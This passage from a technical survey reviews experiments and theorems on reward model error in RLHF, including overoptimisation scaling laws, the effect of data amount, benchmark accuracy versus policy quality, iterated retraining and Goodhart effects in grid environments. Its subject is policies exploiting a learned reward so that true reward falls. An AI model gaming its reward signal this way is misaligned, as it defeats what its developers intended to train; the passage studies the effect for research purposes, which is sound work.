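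Wrong rejections matter more when retries are limited. In Botta and colleagues' coding experiment, which allowed only four backtracks, rejecting text that the verifier rated less than 10% likely to be correct worked better than using a 50% threshold (71.4% versus 67.6%).

The verifier's training data must also include the situations that its own mistakes create. Balcan and colleagues construct a model that often proposes a particular wrong step after a wrong rejection, but almost never proposes it otherwise. Records of the model working with a perfect verifier contain no wrong rejections, so they almost never include this step. With $m$ such records, any learner must either reject a constant fraction of correct steps or have a wrong-acceptance rate of order $k/m$, where $k$ measures the complexity of the verifier class. Training on the verifier's own interactions with the model lowers the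 wrong-acceptance rate to about $1/m$, with a wrong-rejection rate of about $k/m$. A human expert does not have to label every interaction if each training problem comes with a complete list of its correct solutions, because a partial solution is then correct exactly when it is the beginning of a solution on the list.

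## What experiments show about reward error and policy quality

The regret bounds assume the most harmful arrangement of errors possible for a given average error. Experiments with real reward models show overoptimisation, in which learned reward rises while true reward falls, but it sets in much more gradually than the worst case allows.

### True reward against distance from the base model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as a policy moves away from the base model. Because human labels cost too much, they used the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons. They then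 optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each reward model, by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning (RL).

With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the measure of distance, these formulas fit the gain in true reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. The gain from best-of-N peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. The gain from RL peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data with $N$ up to 1,000, then found that it also fit data with $N$ up to 60,000.

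For best-of-N, the bound $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon_2$ on the gap between learned and true reward grows as $\sqrt N$, so it rises almost eightfold between those two values of $N$. The measured gap grew much less. The learned reward eventually rose roughly in proportion to $d$, so the gap is the sum of a term proportional to $d$ and a term proportional to $d^2$, which is the KL divergence. The KL divergence rose only from 5.9 to 10.0, a factor of 1.7.

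Light-tailed errors would explain the difference. For any policy $\pi$, base model $d_0$ and number $t>0$,

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r-r]\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,d_0)+\log\mathbb E_{d_0}\big[e^{t(\hat r-r)}\big]}{t}.$$

If large overestimates are exponentially rare in the base model's responses, the right-hand side is finite for some $t$, and the gap grows at most linearly with KL. This agrees with Kwa and colleagues' finding that open reward models mostly have light tails.

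Larger reward models were more robust. In the RL experiments, $\alpha$ was about the same for all sizes, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as size increased, which moves the peak farther out and makes it higher. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whatever their size and amount of data, but the evidence, from best-of-N with $N=1{,}000$, was weak. Held-out loss is the closest quantity in the study to an average error on the data.

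In a study that compared only two policy sizes, the larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less than the smaller one because it started from a higher true reward. True reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between learned and true reward was almost the same.

KL divergence from the base model was a poor way to compare methods, since RL moved much farther than best-of-N for the same gain. A KL penalty didn't raise the true reward at a given KL divergence. It only made training settle earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

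The shape of the RL curve is also uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. The formula has half the error of a quadratic in KL, but about the same error as a quadratic in $d$.

Gao and colleagues measured only the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, not any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

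### How the peak depends on the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size they trained were hardly better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data helped, but they found no simple formula for how much. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times didn't.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a formula. In their theoretical model, the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. After $M$ comparisons, no policy within a KL divergence $K$ of the base model can gain more than

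$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the best of $n$ normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average. A policy that moves farther than this has no more information to use. With suitably chosen comparisons, a policy can reach this limit up to a constant factor, even if the labels are noisy.

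Their rule is therefore to let the KL divergence grow as $\log M$. The earlier bound gives the same rule. The mean squared error of a well-specified reward model shrinks roughly as $1/M$, so $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon_2$ stays small until $C$ is comparable to $M$. A policy that keeps only the best $1/C$ of the base model's responses has a KL divergence of $\log C$, so the divergence can grow to about $\log M$.

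To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then measured the highest true reward that best-of-N reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$.

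$\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the data for the smallest model don't distinguish it from $\sqrt{\log M}$. With noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the two larger models better. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, $\log M$ fitted the smallest model slightly better.

Either way, extra data has rapidly diminishing returns. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, a trillion comparisons give only twice the gain of 1,000.

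The experiment is stronger evidence for the formula than for the explanation. In the theoretical model, comparisons give no information about responses outside the data. But none of the test responses were in the data, so the reward models must have generalised from features that the prompts share. The researchers also increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts.

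### Benchmark accuracy and the trained policy

Engineers usually choose a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of benchmark questions on which it scores the better response higher. This measures average error on responses that may differ from those produced by the policy being trained.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well a reward model's benchmark score predicts results. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of which require the reward model to pick the one correct response out of four. They then used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from one language model on seven standard tests. The average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average test result.

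In RL experiments that trained the same language model with 17 reward models, the benchmark was much less informative. It identified the worst reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. The policies were much worse when the reward model started from a different model than the policy did or was trained on different kinds of prompts. In those cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy.

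Coverage may explain part of the contrast. Best-of-16 makes no response more than 16 times as likely as the base model does, so average error is a fair guide to the errors on the responses it selects. RL has no such limit and can move farther from the base model. But Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each set of training runs, so their results don't show any later decline in true performance.

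Results from other benchmarks are mixed. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out reasons before they judge. On one benchmark, the correlation between their accuracy and the quality of the trained policies was only 0.366, though accuracy ranged only from 73% to 76%, which would weaken any correlation. A score that also assessed the stated reasons predicted policy quality better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models respect individual preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with policy quality than those of other benchmarks, for both best-of-N and RL.

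### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Ranking accuracy does not measure how far apart a reward model's scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow if the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to write. The time needed for a fixed gain in reward grows at least as fast as the variance of these scores to the power $-1/3$, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.

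In their main experiment, the reward model ArmoRM supplied the true reward, and the policy was a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five reward models on comparisons between responses, varying the share of prompts whose responses came from the policy rather than from a standard dataset. A sixth reward model ranked every pair correctly but had artificially compressed scores.

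| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. For about the first two epochs, even training on the true reward was slower than training on one of the learned rewards. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of rewards, and the artificial one contributes to the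 negative correlation with accuracy.

In the basic bound, slow training appears as the shortfall $\eta$ in learned return, which is separate from the reward error. Razin and colleagues found that accuracy mattered more later in training, because after long enough training on a learned reward, the true reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate had the highest variance and produced the largest gain in learned reward, but not in true reward. The best reward model also depended on the policy.

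Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, examine which errors affect training. They prove that errors on responses that the initial policy rarely writes have little effect for a limited time, even with exact gradients. Their theorem covers a single prompt and a policy whose scores are linear in known features. Suppose that no feature vector is longer than 1 and no reward is wrong by more than 1. Training on the learned reward then keeps the policy within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the one trained on the true reward up to time $T$, if the initial probability of the misjudged responses is at most

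$$\frac{2\times0.01}{e^{10T}}.$$

This is about one in a million for $T=1$ and one in 24 billion for $T=2$. Early in training, a policy may therefore be safe from the rare flaw that dominates the basic bound, but the guarantee weakens exponentially as training continues.

Some reward errors help training. In the earlier three-response example, the first training step on the true reward favoured the second-best response, which had a probability of 0.7, over the best one. If the reward model gives the second-best response a reward of 0 instead of 0.9, the step raises the best response's score four times as much as before and lowers the second-best response's score. The policy then reaches the best response sooner, even though the average reward error is 0.63.

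Shang and colleagues use this analysis to weight ranking mistakes by the harm they do. In experiments with three families of language models, the weighted measures usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### Fresh comparisons during training

If errors do harm because the policy has left the data behind, new labels on its current responses should help. Gao and colleagues worked out what their RL formula implies for this practice. Suppose training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. The final gain is then

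$$d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k),$$

which is $\beta d\log k$ more than with a single reward model. Going from one stage to two adds $0.69\,\beta d$, while going from four to five adds only $0.22\,\beta d$.

If the policy is also allowed to move farther as $k$ grows, the highest achievable gain under the same formula is proportional to $k$. The gain can't grow indefinitely when rewards are bounded, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of stages.

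Wolf and Kirk (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated retraining on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with simulated human feedback. Overoptimisation tended to decrease over the rounds as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but performance improved less each round. Restarting each round from the base model was robust but limited how far the policy could improve.

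The table from Razin and colleagues suggests how such data helps. As the policy's own responses rise from 0% to 100% of the training data, the reward model's accuracy on those responses rises by 7 percentage points, and its accuracy on the dataset's responses falls by 13. Ten points of that loss come from the increase from 75% to 100%, which barely raises accuracy on the policy's responses. Reward models that were accurate only on the dataset's responses were poor at training the policy and tended to cause overoptimisation.

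### Training a new policy on an old reward model

A reward model trained on data from the current policy as it changes can be unfit for training any other policy. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and policies together, then froze each reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch.

The researchers' main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, collected while a first policy was training. They varied how long that policy trained, up to 8 million steps in total, without changing the number of comparisons. For each training length, they trained ten reward models and five new policies on each. Training the first policy for longer improved it but made the new policies worse.

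McKinney and colleagues think coverage is the reason. When the first policy trained for longer, most of the comparisons showed good running, and few showed the transition from bad to good. A new policy starts by running badly, and the reward model had little data on that.

A second test shows more directly that the learned reward can have large errors outside the data. In a 20×20 grid with two rooms, the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The first policies mostly stayed there, so the data contained little about the outer room, where the learned reward had false peaks. Some new policies did much better than the first ones, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the first one. Averaging lowers the false peaks because they differ from model to model.

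In a simpler 10×10 grid, training the first policy for longer did not harm new policies, even though the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards began to rise after 400,000 steps. Comparing the two grids doesn't isolate the effect of size, because their layouts and rewards also differ.

### Environment size and horizon

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to testing the effect of size. They simulated grids, trees and random environments with up to 512 states. For each environment they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and blended the two to make a series of learned rewards. They then optimised each learned reward with increasing strength. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true return rose and then fell. This share depends on how many of the blends are close to the true reward, so it does not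 estimate how often the same thing happens in real tasks.

Their explanation is geometric. The possible occupancies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in the same space. At first the policy moves in the learned reward's direction, which also raises the true return if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it has to move along that face instead, and the new direction may lower the true return.

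A designer who knows an upper limit on the angle between the rewards can use a rule based on this picture to decide when to stop. Following the rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment.

In separate experiments on random environments, Karwowski and colleagues varied one property at a time and measured the fall from the peak as a fraction of the range of returns:

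| Property | Correlation with the size of the fall |
|---|---|
| Angle between learned and true reward | 0.29 |
| Discount factor | 0.07 |
| Number of actions | −0.06 |
| Number of states | −0.01 (not significant) |

A longer effective horizon made the falls slightly larger, from a fitted 0.3% of the range at a discount factor of 0 to 1.0% at a discount factor of 1. More states made no detectable difference, and more actions made the falls slightly smaller, although adding either reduces the largest possible $d_{\min}$.

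This is consistent with the basic bound, because the experiments avoid its worst case in two ways. First, the errors are random and spread over all the states rather than concentrated in one place. Second, an agent in these environments has little control over which state it reaches, because each action leads to a random mixture of all the states. With 64 states and 16 actions, the best action for reaching a particular state typically succeeds about 5% of the time, only about three times the average. Adding states therefore barely increases the density ratios that a policy can achieve. The fall from the peak also differs from regret, since a policy that never improves has no fall but may have a large regret.

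The angle measures the distance between whole reward functions, not the average error on a data distribution, which these experiments don't have. The language-model studies train on data, but they vary the reward model, the amount of data or the distance from the base model. None of these studies varies the number of states or the length of the task while holding the average reward error fixed. A direct test would need reward models with equal $\varepsilon$ in environments of increasing size, errors that come from training on data, and policies that can reach the places where those errors are large.
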